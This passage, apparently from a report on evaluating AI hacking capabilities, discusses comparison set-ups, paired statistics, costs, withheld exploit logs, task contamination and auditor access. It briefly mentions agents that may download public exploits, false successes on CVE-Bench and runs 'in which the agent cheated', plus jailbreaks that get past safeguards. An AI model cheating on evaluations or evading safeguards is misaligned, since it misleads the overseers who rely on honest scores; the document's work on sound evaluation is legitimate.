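The blank under "log audit" has caused the most trouble. Rohlf objected that the agent might have downloaded its exploits. The paper could have answered him with one sentence stating how many successful runs had opened a page with a public exploit. OpenAI had asked the researchers not to release their prompts, but the paper mentions no such request about the model version, the limits or this count.

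### A small set of comparison runs

A completed form shows that two scores come from different set-ups, but not how much the difference affects the scores. An evaluator can measure this effect by running the same model on the same tasks in four set-ups.

| Description of the flaw | Scaffold | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Common | Comparing models |
| Withheld | Common | Measuring the effect of the description |
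| Given | Best available | Estimating the danger from known flaws |
| Withheld | Best available | Estimating the danger from flaws the attacker must find |

The fourth set-up is worth including because the effects may not be additive. With a better scaffold, the model might find the flaw without the description, which would then help less. An evaluator who can run only three set-ups should leave out whichever of the last two matters less for the decision at hand.

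Running each task five times in each set-up gives both a single-attempt score and a five-attempt score. To report scores at two budgets without extra runs, the evaluator can run every agent to the larger budget, record when each success came, and count those that came within the smaller one. This works only if the agent doesn't know its budget, because an agent that expects to have six hours may work differently from one that expects two.

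Running the same tasks in each set-up also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks with a description and 40 without, with one run per task in each set-up. The separate 95% intervals, 40 to 60% and 31 to 50%, overlap, so the description might seem to have made no clear difference. But most tasks probably had the same result both times. Let b be the number of tasks solved only with the description, c the number solved only without it, and n the number of tasks. Then

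difference = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

If b is 12 and c is 2, the difference is 10 percentage points with a standard error of 3.6. The 95% interval is about 3 to 17 points, which is good evidence that the description helped. Readers can't calculate this interval from the two percentages alone.

An evaluator who runs each task five times should first average the runs on each task and then compare the averages. Five hundred runs on 100 tasks are not 500 independent tests, because a task that is easy in one run is likely to be easy in the others. In a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe a statistical model that separates the sources of variation in a benchmark score and estimates each item's difficulty.

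### Cost

At the average costs in the original studies, a total of twenty runs per task across the four set-ups would cost about $1,060 for GPT-4 on the 15 flaws and about $620,000 for GPT-5.5 on all 898 ExploitGym tasks. A larger budget per run or a more elaborate scaffold would cost more.

An evaluator can reduce this cost by running the comparisons on a random sample of tasks. For GPT-5.5, a sample of 100 would cost about $69,000. The sample has to be random because evaluators who choose the tasks themselves may pick ones that exaggerate an effect. Sampling would work badly for a weak model that solves only two or three of the 100 tasks, because those successes would be too few to show much difference between set-ups. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice.

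Effort is a weaker excuse for an incomplete form, because evaluators already know the model version, the tasks, the limits and the success rule. The log audit and the human baseline take extra work, but evaluators can reduce the work of the audit by having people check a random sample of the successful runs and reporting the sample size.

### Misuse of prompts and logs

Evaluators have good reason to withhold some logs. A log of a successful run may contain a working exploit, and a good prompt could save an attacker some effort. An exploit for software that many people have not updated could do real harm, but the log of an attack on a staged puzzle with a published solution reveals little new.

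An evaluator can still publish the rest of the form. Knowing that an agent had two hours, one attempt and no internet access doesn't help anyone break into a computer system. For the withheld parts, the evaluator can publish a hash, as Anthropic did for the undisclosed flaws that Mythos Preview found. An auditor who later sees the prompts or logs can use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed them since publication.

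Auditors need the logs because a summary can't show whether a success was genuine. If an evaluator shares the logs with no one, readers have to trust the scorer. CAISI discovered the false successes on CVE-Bench only by going through its old logs.

### Contamination from released tasks

Publishing the tasks lets others repeat a test, but it also lets the answers leak into the next model's training data. Happe and Cito expect this to happen to every public test eventually. They suggest changing names, passwords and file paths each time a test starts, and adding a canary, a unique string that makes it easier to detect whether a model was trained on the text containing it. Neither measure stops a model from learning the method of attack.

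Testing only on flaws published after the model's training cutoff also has limits. Research on a flaw, or even an exploit for it, may have been public before the flaw got its CVE entry. Such a test also leaves out older techniques, which still matter because many company networks run old software.

Private task sets are the most reliable protection. CAISI uses a version of CVE-Bench with private tasks added, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a wider NIST programme that tests models on data they have not seen. However, outsiders can't check whether private tasks, such as BB Arena's private labs, are fair or work at all.

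An evaluator can publish a random part of its task pool and keep the rest private. Outsiders can then inspect the public tasks to judge the quality of the whole pool. The random split makes the two parts about equally hard, so if later models score much higher on the public part, leaked answers are the likely reason.

### Commercial interests

AI companies have reasons to withhold details. A scaffold may be a product, a list of disabled safeguards may reveal how the remaining ones work, and a full set of comparison runs will include some unflattering scores. A company that chooses which results to publish can report its own model's score with the best set-up and a rival's score with a plain one.

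Some companies may nevertheless want a common standard. In July 2026 Axios reported that leading companies were objecting to the government's largely improvised testing. Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a shared benchmark that would measure how much harm a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) allows. The benchmark would not compare models' hacking ability, but the joint work suggests that competitors can agree on a test when they all gain from it.

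Giving auditors controlled access would answer most of the companies' objections. An outside body would see the prompts, logs and private tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish only its findings. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with outside organisations, such as national AI safety institutes.

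The unpublished US framework shows that access alone does not help readers. The auditor would also have to publish the completed form, marking which entries it had checked against the logs and which the company had refused to fill in. The auditor should choose which runs to inspect, because a company could leave out those in which the agent cheated.
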